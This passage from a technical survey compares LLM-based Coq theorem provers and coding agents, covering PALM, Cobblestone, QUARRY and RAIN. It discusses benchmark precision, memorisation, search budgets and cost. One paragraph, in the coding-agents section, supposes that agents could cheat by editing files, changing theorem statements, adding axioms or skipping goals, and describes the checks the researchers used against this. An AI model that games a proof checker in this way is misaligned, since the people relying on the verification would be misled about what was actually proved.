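One of the theorems is that a ≤ a · a for every integer a. GPT-3.5 split the proof into zero, positive and negative cases, and proved the first. In the positive case it started an induction that went wrong. PALM removed the induction and called CoqHammer, which proved the case from three library lemmas. CoqHammer also finished the negative case. GPT-3.5 contributed little beyond the split, which CoqHammer needed to complete the proof.

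These are the results on 10,842 CoqGym theorems:

| Language model | Alone | With PALM |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 402 (3.7%) | 4,377 (40.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 689 (6.4%) | 4,614 (42.6%) |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 386 (3.6%) | 4,155 (38.3%) |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 7 (0.1%) | 3,433 (31.7%) |

With GPT-3.5, PALM proves more than twice as many theorems as Proverbot9001 in the same experiment. It also proves 129 theorems whose human proofs have at least 20 tactics, compared with 30 for Proverbot9001.

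Most of PALM's proofs depend on CoqHammer. Without step 4, PALM proves only 702 theorems (6.5%). With it, even the model in the last row of the table, which can prove almost nothing alone, reaches 31.7%. When a draft is useless, PALM keeps undoing tactics until little more than the opening `intros` is left, and CoqHammer then has to prove almost the original theorem. PALM's developers don't report how CoqHammer does alone on these theorems, but First and Brun reported 26.6% on a similar set. GPT-3.5's drafts may therefore add roughly 9 to 14 percentage points.

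PALM's developers also examined 100 failures. In 58 of them, PALM hadn't given the model a lemma that the proof needed. In 39, the draft lacked a necessary tactic, such as `induction`, which neither the repairs nor CoqHammer can supply.

### Cobblestone: keep the parts that work

PALM queries the language model only once, for a draft proof. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that makes further queries, but only about the parts that failed. It first tries CoqHammer on the whole theorem. If that fails, GPT-4 writes four complete proofs, and Cobblestone searches each one for usable pieces.

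Coq normally stops at the first error, which hides anything correct that comes later. Cobblestone replaces the failing tactic and the rest of its branch with `admit`, a placeholder that lets Coq skip a goal, and then checks the other branches. It keeps the branches that work and starts again on each goal it skipped. It does this up to five times per theorem, for a total of 20 samples from the model. The final proof contains no placeholders.

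Kasibatla and colleagues give the example of proving that if node i is a neighbour of node j in a graph, then the graph stores a set of neighbours for j that contains i. GPT-4's draft chose the right set with `exists (adj g j)` and split the goal in two, but failed to prove either half. Cobblestone kept the split, and CoqHammer proved the second half immediately. For the first half, GPT-4 wrote another faulty proof, but CoqHammer was able to finish from its first step, which unfolded two definitions.

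To limit the cost, Kasibatla and colleagues tested on a random sample of 100 theorems from CoqGym's test set, which they call CoqGym100:

| Method | Theorems proved, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Proverbot9001 | 17 |
| GPT-4, 20 whole proofs | 25 |
| CoqHammer | 30 |
| PALM, one run | 34 |
| GPT-4, 20 whole proofs, or CoqHammer | 37 |
| Cobblestone | 48 |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52 |

The 15 runs of PALM used about as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, as one run of Cobblestone. With those 15 runs, PALM proved slightly more theorems than Cobblestone, and the two together proved 61.

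Cobblestone proved 44 of its 48 theorems in the first round, using the first four drafts and CoqHammer, so asking again about the failed parts added only four. Without CoqHammer it proved only 25, the same number GPT-4 proved by writing whole proofs.

### QUARRY: choose a plan before proving it

Cobblestone can divide a theorem only where a tactic such as `induction` or `split` divides it, but many proofs need an intermediate fact that a person has to think of. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, June 2026) introduced QUARRY, which prompts the language model for such facts directly.

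The main example is a theorem about the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. If two nodes both have this many neighbours and aren't neighbours themselves, removing one leaves the maximum unchanged, because the other keeps all its neighbours. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs with roughly this plan, and Coq rejected all eight. Among other mistakes, each used lemmas that didn't exist.

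QUARRY makes such lemmas part of the plan. If CoqHammer can't prove a goal, the model proposes up to eight plans, each consisting of new lemmas and a short proof of the goal that uses them. Coq checks each short proof while temporarily accepting the lemmas without proof, which removes plans that would fail even if all their lemmas were true. QUARRY then picks one of the remaining plans and treats each of its lemmas as a new goal.

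A bad choice can waste the whole time limit, so QUARRY first estimates how hard each lemma l will be for CoqHammer:

```
d(l) = θ · φ(l) + β
score(plan) = the largest d(l) among the plan's lemmas
```

Here φ(l) is a list of 28 measurements, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. The weights θ and the constant β are fixed in advance. QUARRY chooses the plan with the lowest score. In the graph example, the four lemmas of the chosen plan had difficulties of 0.12, 0.38, 0.51 and 0.34, so its score was the maximum, 0.51. Another plan scored 0.89 because one of its lemmas needed a complicated induction. Using the maximum makes sense because a single unprovable lemma makes the whole plan fail, however easy the others are.

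The weights come from 200 goals in other CoqGym projects. For each pair of plans for the same goal where one succeeded and one failed, training reduces

```
loss = max(0, μ − (s_failed − s_succeeded))²
```

where each s is a plan's score and μ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only if the failed plan scores at least μ higher than the successful one.

With GPT-5.2 and ten minutes per theorem, QUARRY proved 55 of the CoqGym100 theorems. The model proposed eight plans per goal, and QUARRY took the valid plan with the best score. It proved 51 when it took the first valid plan instead, and 38 when the model proposed only one plan per goal. Having more plans to check therefore added 13 theorems, and ranking them added four. Without CoqHammer, QUARRY proved 41 theorems, three quarters of its full score, while Cobblestone kept about half of its own. This suggests that CoqHammer is becoming less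 essential as language models improve.

QUARRY also has the highest CoqGym100 scores in these experiments. It proved 58 theorems with the newer GPT-5.4, and 62 with GPT-5.2 when Cobblestone replaced CoqHammer for the individual lemmas and the time limit was 20 minutes.

### How precise is a score out of 100?

If a prover succeeds on a share p of all test theorems, its score on a random sample of n theorems has a 95% margin of error of about

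```
1.96 × √( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

QUARRY proved 55% of a sample of 100 theorems. The 95% margin of error for a sample that size is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a rate of about 45% to 65% on the full test set. With 10,782 theorems, the margin would be less than one point.

Comparing two provers on the same 100 theorems can be more precise, because only the theorems that just one of them proves matter. PALM's 15 runs proved 13 theorems that Cobblestone missed, and Cobblestone proved 9 that PALM missed. Two equally good provers would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the result doesn't show which is better.

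QUARRY's lead over PALM, 55 to 48, is also uncertain. Its reported added value implies that QUARRY proved 13 theorems that PALM missed and PALM proved six that QUARRY missed. If the two provers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The exact split is unclear, because the combined figure for three benchmarks implies six fewer theorems for QUARRY. The evidence is much stronger on 100 theorems from coq-wigderson, a verified graph-colouring project. Only QUARRY proved 16 of them and only PALM proved three, a split that chance would produce less than once in 200 tries.

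### Why the old and new percentages don't compare

It is tempting to put QUARRY's 55% next to ASTactic's 12% and conclude that provers have become more than four times as good. But even the same tool gets quite different scores in different experiments:

| Method | Over 10,000 theorems | CoqGym100, *Cobblestone* | CoqGym100, *Planning to Hammer* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoqHammer | 26.6% | 30% | 19% |
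| Proverbot9001 | 17.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Whole proofs from a language model | 3.7% (GPT-3.5) | 25% (GPT-4) | 45% (GPT-5.2) |
| PALM | 40.4% (GPT-3.5) | 52% (GPT-4, 15 runs) | 48% (GPT-5.2) |
| Cobblestone | | 48% (GPT-4) | 38% (GPT-5.2) |
| QUARRY | | | 55% (GPT-5.2) |

CoqHammer, which uses no language model, scores 30% in one column and 19% in the next. The theorems should be the same, because Zhang, Di and colleagues followed *Cobblestone*'s choice of benchmark. The difference probably comes from the installation, such as the versions of Coq and the external provers. Zhang, Di and colleagues used Coq 8.10, while ASTactic ran on 8.9.

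Cobblestone's score fell by ten points even though it used a newer language model. Zhang, Di and colleagues attribute the drop to the ten-minute limit, because Cobblestone's repairs can take a long time. But its successful runs in the original experiment took only 2.5 minutes on average. Unless GPT-5.2 was much slower than GPT-4, the weaker CoqHammer seems at least as likely a cause.

Zhang, Di and colleagues reran every tool with the same model and time limit, which avoids most of these problems within one column. Their results also show how much the language models themselves have improved. GPT-5.2 proved 45 theorems by writing whole proofs, without CoqHammer or any repair, so QUARRY's elaborate planning added ten more.

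### CoqStoq and the coding agents

CoqGym's old version of Coq is increasingly inconvenient, and several recent papers use CoqStoq instead. CoqStoq was introduced with Rango and runs on Coq 8.18. Rango proved 32% of CoqStoq's test theorems.

In *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (April 2026), Sun, Shi and colleagues reported that ReCent-Prover, using OpenAI's o4-mini, proved 138 of 200 random CoqStoq theorems (69%). ReCent-Prover also starts with CoqHammer, which alone proved 55. If CoqHammer fails, the model writes a plan in English, and the prover looks for lemmas whose English descriptions match the plan's steps. This search can find a lemma about rearranging a multiplication even if the goal is full of unrelated symbols. The model then writes tactics and reviews the risky ones. For example, it may reject an induction whose hypothesis is too weak to use, even though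 Coq accepts the tactic. With an ordinary text search for lemmas and no review, ReCent-Prover proved 118 of the theorems.

More recent results are much higher. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, tested coding agents, which are language models that can search a project, edit files and run programs. An agent writes a proof, runs Coq, reads the errors and revises the proof until Coq accepts it or 30 minutes have passed. One of the agents, also called RAIN, was made for Coq. It adds the proof state to each error message and reports errors from several branches at once. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which were also tested, are general programming agents.

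Each agent attempted 100 random CoqStoq theorems ten times:

| Language model | Agent | Successful attempts | Theorems proved at least once |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | 95 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | RAIN | 89.8% | 94 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | OpenCode | 86.3% | 91 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | 93 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | RAIN | 36.7% | 55 |
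| Qwen3.5-Flash | OpenCode | 26.4% | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 24.2% | 51 |

A general agent with a strong model can therefore prove nearly all of these theorems. The choice of model affects the rate far more than the choice of agent. Claude Code's rate rises by 61 percentage points when DeepSeek replaces Qwen, and using RAIN instead of Claude Code with DeepSeek adds four points. In a separate test with DeepSeek on 93 CoqStoq theorems, PALM proved 61 in up to 40 tries and RAIN proved 84 in one try.

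An agent has more ways to cheat than a tactic predictor, because it can edit files. Zhou and colleagues count a proof only if Coq accepts the project, the theorem statement hasn't changed, and the agent hasn't added an axiom or skipped a goal.

Long proofs are still difficult. In a second series of ten attempts per theorem, RAIN with DeepSeek proved 95 of the 100 theorems at least once. It succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts on theorems whose human proofs have at most 30 steps, but in only 51.8% of its attempts on the 11 theorems with longer proofs. The five theorems it never proved in this series all came from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which is written in its own compact style.

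Agents can also do much worse under other conditions. In *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten minutes for each of 200 theorems from CompCert and three other projects. It proved 71 without CoqHammer and 101 with it. It proved 111 when CoqHammer could also use tactics that another language model had extracted from standard-library proofs. The theorems and model differ from those in *RAIN*, but the shorter time limit probably matters too, since Claude Code with DeepSeek averaged about seven and a half minutes in *RAIN* even on theorems it could prove.

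### What a proof costs

The older predictors run on a researcher's own computer, but providers of commercial language models charge for every token. A run of Cobblestone costs an average of $1.25 and takes 14.7 minutes. On CoqGym100 the average was $1.46, or $146 for the whole sample, which comes to about $3 for each of the 48 theorems proved. Successful runs cost $0.23 each, so more than 90% of the money went on theorems that Cobblestone failed to prove. At $1.46 per theorem, running it on the full test set of 12,161 theorems would cost nearly $18,000, which explains why the samples are so small.

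Prices have since fallen a lot. On theorems that both agents proved at least once, an attempt using GPT-5.4 cost an average of $0.62 with Codex and $0.52 with RAIN. With DeepSeek, RAIN cost $0.014 per attempt. These averages leave out theorems that at least one agent never proved, which are probably the most expensive.

The agents use many more tokens than earlier provers. RAIN averaged about 3 million per CoqStoq theorem in one run with DeepSeek, while ReCent-Prover averaged 67,000 with o4-mini, not counting the tokens used to prepare its lemma descriptions. Lower token prices have made this affordable.

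### Proofs that a model may already have read

CoqGym's split by project keeps the test proofs out of ASTactic's training data, but it can't keep them out of a general language model's. The projects were public before CoqGym's release in 2019, so the training data of a model trained on public code may include the human proof of any test theorem. A proof reproduced from memory is still correct, but it doesn't show that the model could prove a new theorem.

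*Proof Automation with Large Language Models* leaves the verdi theorems out of its test because the prover's developers had used them to study errors. Its discussion of threats to the results doesn't mention that the other projects may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

Kasibatla and colleagues tested for the problem with 100 theorems from each of three newer projects: coq-wigderson, PnVRocqLib and coq-bb5. All three appeared after September 2021, the end of GPT-4's training data. The averages below follow from their results:

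| Method | CoqGym100 | Average of the newer projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoqHammer | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4, 20 whole proofs | 25% | 25% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 42% |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4's score for writing whole proofs was the same on CoqGym and the newer projects, though it should have been lower on the newer ones if GPT-4 had memorised many CoqGym proofs. Cobblestone's drop is small enough to be chance, and CoqHammer, which can't memorise proofs, dropped by almost as much. PALM's drop is too large for chance. Memorised proofs could be part of the reason, but then it is odd that GPT-4 by itself did equally well on CoqGym and the newer projects.

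Coq-wigderson can't reliably test whether newer models have memorized proofs, because it has been public since March 2022 and GPT-5.2 may have been trained on it. Zhang, Di and colleagues therefore added TransBench58, a set of 58 problems they translated into Coq from the programming language Rust. QUARRY proved nine, and no other tool proved more than two. But CoqHammer, which doesn't use a language model, also fell from 19% on CoqGym100 to zero. The new problems are clearly harder, so the low scores are only weak evidence that the language models had memorized earlier proofs.

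As a separate precaution, Sun and colleagues stop ReCent-Prover from looking up lemmas that aren't yet available at that point in the project. They also compare it with Cobblestone, with both provers using GPT-4 and at most 20 calls per theorem. ReCent-Prover proved 114 of 222 theorems and Cobblestone proved 93. The scores quoted for other tools imply that 200 of the 222 theorems came from PnVRocqLib and coq-bb5. ReCent-Prover proved 105 of those 200, so it can prove about half of the theorems in projects that GPT-4 shouldn't have read.

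The best test for memorisation so far is in *RAIN*. Zhou and colleagues took 100 theorems from Parcas, a project about the running time of parallel programs. Its author published it on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model. RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts, OpenCode in 90.1% and Claude Code in 88.4%. All three rates are slightly higher than on CoqStoq. Parcas may be easier, and the model's training data surely included similar proofs, but the model can't have memorised these. Zhou and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 on Parcas, so there is no such check on Codex's 94.7% on CoqStoq.

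## How much of the gain is the model, and how much the search budget?

The coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while ASTactic stopped after 300 tactics. The tools tested on CoqGym itself also had very different budgets, which the papers report in different units. In the table below, a dash means the row's paper doesn't give the figure. TacTok's settings come from First and Brun, who describe the search it shares with Diva. The two rows marked "rerun" come from Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study.

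| Tool | Theorems | Searches | Time limit | Tactic limit | Width | Hardware or language model | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|---:|
| ASTactic | 13,137 | 1 | 10 min | 300 | 20 | 2 processor cores | 12.2% |
| ASTactic, rerun | 13,137 | 1 | 10 min | 300 | 20 | shared 64-core server | 12.1% |
| Passport, rerun | 13,137 | 1 | 10 min | 300 | 20 | shared 64-core server | 10.9% |
| TacTok | 10,782 | 2 | 10 min each | – | 20 | – | 12.9% |
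| Diva | 10,782 | 62 | 10 min each | – | 20 | – | 21.7% |
| CoqHammer | 13,137 | 4 provers at once | 10 min | does not apply | does not apply | 2 processor cores | 24.8% |
| Proverbot9001 | 12,161 | 1 | none | depth limit only | – | – | 19.7% |
| QEDCartographer | 12,161 | 1 | – | 512 steps | – | – | 20.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, online | 3,400 | 1 | 10 min | – | – | 1 processor core | 28.4% |
| Cobblestone | 100 | 1 | 10 min | about 60 requests | – | GPT-5.2 | 38% |
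| QUARRY | 100 | 1 | 10 min | 60 requests | 8 plans | GPT-5.2 | 55% |

The rates for Proverbot9001 and QEDCartographer are the reported counts, 2,400 and 2,445, divided by 12,161. *QEDCartographer* measures its "time budget" in search steps and gives neither a time in seconds nor a description of the computer. The number of searches for Diva is uncertain, since *Graph2Tac* lists 64 instead of 62.

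A faster processor hardly helps ASTactic, because its searches usually reach the limit on tactics before the time limit. When ASTactic was rerun on a different computer, it proved almost the same number of theorems as in the original test. A faster processor would help a prover with only a time limit much more.

### One model, four scores

Four papers give four success rates for the original ASTactic:

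| Source | Theorems proved | Out of | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yang and Deng | about 1,600 | 13,137 | 12.2% |
| First and Brun | 1,322 | 10,782 | 12.3% |
| *QEDCartographer* | about 1,322 | 12,161 | 10.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,595 | 13,137 | 12.1% |

The highest and lowest rates for the same proofs differ by 1.4 percentage points. Several published improvements over ASTactic are smaller. TacTok gains 0.6 points, adding names to ASTactic gains 0.4, and trying common tactic pairs first gains 0.7. Each of these comparisons uses the same theorems on both sides, so the differences in counting don't affect it. But comparing ASTactic's score from one paper with a new tool's score from another could easily create or hide a gain of this size.

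Diva's paper reports that it proved 21.7% of theorems and QEDCartographer's paper reports 21.4%, but QEDCartographer proved more theorems, 2,445 to Diva's 2,338. It isn't clear which result is better, because QEDCartographer could also attempt theorems that Diva's software couldn't read.

### Four ways to raise a score

A new tool can score higher than an old one for four reasons:

- **Ranking.** The model puts useful tactics nearer the top of its list, because of better training, a better design or more information about the theorem.
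- **Order.** The search makes better use of the same suggestions, for example by leaving a bad branch sooner.
- **Budget.** The tool runs more searches, tries more tactics or has more time.
- **Test set.** The tool attempts different theorems, or its developers count unreadable theorems differently.

Most of the published gains fit into this scheme, though some have more than one cause:

| Gain | Size | Main source | How firm is this? |
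|---|---:|---|---|
| CoqHammer, from 20 seconds to 10 minutes | about 920 theorems | budget | Firm, since only the time changed |
| ASTactic, from width 1 to 20 | about 1,470 | budget | Firm, since the model stayed the same |
| TacTok over ASTactic | 66 | budget | Firm, since neither of TacTok's models beats ASTactic alone |
| Diva over ASTactic | 1,016 | budget, spent on varied rankings | Firm that no single ranking improved |
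| Names added to the retrained Tok | 321 | ranking | Firm for that model |
| Names added to Tok, in the rerun | 23 | ranking, if anything | Weak, since retraining alone can change the total this much |
| Common pairs first, four models | 74 to 163 | order | Fairly firm, since each model stayed the same |
| A* over depth-first search | 186 | order | Firm at 512 steps, but only 45 if depth-first search has no step limit |
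| Proverbot9001 over ASTactic | about 1,080 | all four | Firm that it proves more, but nobody has separated the causes |
| ASTactic, from 12.3% to 10.9% | −1.4 points | test set | Firm, since the proofs are the same |
| QUARRY, from one plan to eight | 17 of 100 | budget and order | Fairly firm |
| QUARRY, with its plans ranked | 4 of 100 | order | Weak on its own |

More of the well-supported gains come from search budget and order than from ranking. Ranking still matters, because ASTactic's trained ranking lets it find a proof within a few hundred tactics. But later changes to the model's inputs have improved surprisingly little on the original ASTactic with a single search.

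A model can also get better at predicting human tactics without proving more theorems. *Graph2Tac* compares two versions of its main model, one saved after two days of training and one after 20. On human proofs kept out of training, the earlier version's prediction exactly matched the human tactic at 49.7% of steps, and the later version's at 56.7%. The share of test theorems proved fell slightly, from 26.7% to 26.1%. With only one training run this may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to use prediction accuracy in place of a proof count.

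The four sources also interact. ASTactic proves 252 more theorems than Tac with the original search order, but only 179 more when both try common pairs first. About 30% of the lead that seemed to come from ASTactic's ranking disappears when the search changes. A researcher who changes the model and the search together can't tell how much each contributed without also testing each change alone.

### A paired test

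TacTok and ASTactic attempted the same 10,782 theorems, so it is possible to test whether TacTok's lead could be chance. First and Brun published a Venn diagram that gives these counts:

| | ASTactic proves it | ASTactic fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **TacTok proves it** | 1,124 | 264 |
| **TacTok fails** | 198 | 9,196 |

McNemar's test uses only the 462 theorems on which the tools disagree. If the tools were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the two counts would be close. The test statistic is

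```
(264 − 198)² / (264 + 198) = 4,356 / 462 ≈ 9.4
```

With fair coins, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in 20 and 9.4 about twice in 1,000. If the theorems are independent, TacTok's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of theorems.

The test doesn't account for TacTok's second search. TacTok's two searches together prove 5% more theorems than ASTactic's one. In the rerun, searching twice with the same ASTactic model, once in the original order and once with common pairs first, proves 15% more theorems than searching once. The test sets differ, but a second search can produce a larger gain than TacTok's without a new model.

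The test also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the developers retrained the models. First and Brun's ten copies of Tac differ only in the order of their training examples, but the best copy proved 1,098 theorems and the worst 1,058. Together, the ten copies proved 1,232 different theorems. The best and worst copies can therefore disagree on at most 2 × 1,232 − 1,098 − 1,058 = 308 theorems, so the test statistic for this pair is at least 40² / 308 ≈ 5.2.

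That value is above 3.84, so the test would usually be taken to show that one copy is better than the other. It may well be, but the difference can't come from the design, which is the same for both. Choosing the best and worst of ten also makes a high value more likely. To compare two designs, researchers need to train several copies of each.

The theorems are also not independent. They come from only 26 projects, and neighbouring theorems often have nearly the same proof. *Graph2Tac* notes that an error in one test theorem can cause an error in a later one in the same file. If the disagreements came in groups of m theorems that all favoured the same system, the correct statistic would be 9.4 / m. Groups of two or three would bring it down to about 3.84.

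To see how much the difference between the tools depends on a few projects, one can draw 26 projects at random from the 26, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The recalculated differences would probably vary widely, since seven projects contain two thirds of the theorems.

The same test gives much stronger results for some changes in search order:

| Comparison | Only the new search proves | Only the old search proves | Statistic |
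|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A* and depth-first search, 512 steps | 271 | 87 | 95 |
| Tac, common pairs first | 327 | 164 | 54 |
| Tok, common pairs first | 329 | 199 | 32 |
| ASTactic, common pairs first | 240 | 150 | 21 |
| Passport, common pairs first | 246 | 172 | 13 |

In each row, both sides use one search and the same tactic predictor, so neither a second search nor a lucky training run can explain the difference. Related theorems are still a concern, but much less so for the larger values. Groups of about 25 related theorems would be needed to bring the A* result down to 3.84, while groups of three or four would be enough for Passport.

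### What happens when a pool has to share its time

A pool of models can look much better than a single model because each member gets the full time limit. The table gives an invented example that compares a pool of five models with one of its members. It lists the time each theorem needs, in minutes. For the pool, this is the search time of whichever model is fastest on that theorem.

| Theorem | Single model | Fastest model in the pool |
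|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 |
| D | 3 | 1.5 |
| E | 8 | 5 |
| F | 20 | 1 |
| G | 45 | 6 |
| H | never | 1.8 |
| I | never | 4 |
| J | never | 9 |

If every model gets ten minutes, the single model proves five theorems and the pool proves all ten. But the pool has used up to 50 minutes per theorem. There are two ways to make the budgets equal:

| Total time per theorem | Single model | Pool | Pool's lead |
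|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes for the single model, 50 for the pool | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 minutes for both | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 50 minutes for both | 7 | 10 | 3 |

With ten minutes in total, each model in the pool gets two minutes. The pool then misses theorem E, which the single model can prove in eight minutes, but proves F and H, which the single model misses. With 50 minutes, the single model can also prove F and G. The pool does better in both fair comparisons, but its lead is smaller than the original result suggests and depends on the total time.

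The result also depends on whether the tools are limited by time or by number of tactics. Diva would keep nearly all its proofs if its 62 models shared ten minutes, as its times with one-second turns show. If they shared ASTactic's limit of 300 tactics instead, each would get fewer than five, and Diva would do very badly, since the proofs that ASTactic finds average six steps. The tactic limit is therefore unfair to Diva, but a time limit is unfair to ASTactic if it still has to stop after 300 tactics, with most of its ten minutes unused. It would be fairer to give both tools the same time and no limit on tactics.

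When the members of a pool share time, some may also turn out not to be worth including. *Graph2Tac* tested CoqHammer's external provers separately and calculated what they would achieve on a single processor core. The prover Vampire found most of the proofs that the others did. Vampire and one of CoqHammer's own tactics, called `best`, proved as many theorems as the whole collection in less time. The other provers are useful only when there are processor cores to spare.

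### Is a bigger budget cheating?

Coq accepts a proof whether it came from a better ranking or from the sixtieth search, so someone who needs a verified compiler has little reason to care which. If running 62 searches overnight costs less than an hour of an expert's time, Diva may be a much better tool than ASTactic, even though no single model in Diva is much better than ASTactic.

Extra computation is also hard to use well. A wider beam eventually lowered ASTactic's score, and retraining the same model ten times added little. First and Brun, however, found a way to gain from dozens of additional searches. QUARRY also improved with more plans to choose from, although Zhang, Di and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about 12 plans per goal. A design that keeps improving as its budget grows has an advantage, especially as computation gets cheaper.

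But this argument makes it more important to report the cost. A user pays for failed searches too, so the relevant figure is

cost per proof = (cost of all attempts, including failures) ÷ (theorems proved).

The average times and success rates in the PALM experiments work out to about three minutes per proof for Proverbot9001 and nearly eight for Passport. The success rates differ only modestly, but Passport takes two and a half times as long per proof.

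Diva's average of 17.2 seconds leaves out the 8,444 theorems it failed to prove, so it can't be used for this calculation. Diva could search for up to 10 hours and 20 minutes on each of those theorems, or about ten years in total. Under the same limits, ASTactic's failures could take about 66 days. The true totals are probably far lower, since many searches run out of tactics before they run out of time, but First and Brun don't report them.

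The amount of computation matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether a model benefits from reading names or the proof history. That researcher needs to compare models that differ only in their input, and extra searches make the effect of the input harder to see.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

Two of the studies already come close to a good standard. In *Graph2Tac*'s main tests, each solver had a single processor core, which also had to run Coq and any external provers. The published data include the seconds, model calls and tactics used for each theorem, so other researchers can apply a different limit without rerunning the provers.

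Zhang, Di and colleagues gave every tool the same time limit and language model, and set QUARRY's limit at 60 requests, the most that Cobblestone would normally make. Even so, which tool used less of the search budget depends on whether it is measured in requests or tokens. On the graph-colouring theorems, QUARRY made fewer requests per theorem than Cobblestone (9.8 compared with 14.4) but used more tokens (45,600 compared with 40,700).

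The researchers also tested search order separately from luck in what the language model writes. They recorded the proposed plans and whether each one succeeded, then sorted the same plans by different rules and recalculated the score, without generating any new text. Ranking each plan by its hardest lemma gave 55 proofs on CoqGym100, ranking by total difficulty gave 53, and ranking by average difficulty gave 50. This method requires trying every plan, including those the normal search would have skipped.

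Three runs of QUARRY with a cheaper model, MiniMax-M2.5, proved 29, 31 and 28 of the 100 theorems. QUARRY gained four theorems by ranking its plans, which is not much more than the difference of three between the best and worst of these runs.

A fair comparison of two provers should hold these things fixed:

- the exact theorems, project versions and version of Coq;
- the projects used for training, and whether the prover may read earlier proofs from the test project;
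- the number of searches and the total time, with no other limit that stops one prover much earlier than the other;
- the processor cores, graphics cards and language model.

The paper should then report:

- the number of theorems proved at several budgets, since one tool may lead at one minute and another at an hour;
- how many searches ended because of each limit, and how many theorems the software couldn't load;
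- the total cost of successes and failures, with the cost of training given separately;
- the results of several training runs, or several samples from a language model;
- if both the model and the search are new, the results for all four combinations of old and new.

Some of this takes a lot of computing time, but testing a random sample of theorems can greatly reduce it. For example, the missing comparison of ASTactic and Diva with equal search budgets could use 500 theorems. With two processor cores for each search, it would take a 64-core server at most a week. The margin of error would be about three or four percentage points, which is small enough to show whether most of Diva's 9.4-point lead remains when the budgets are equal.
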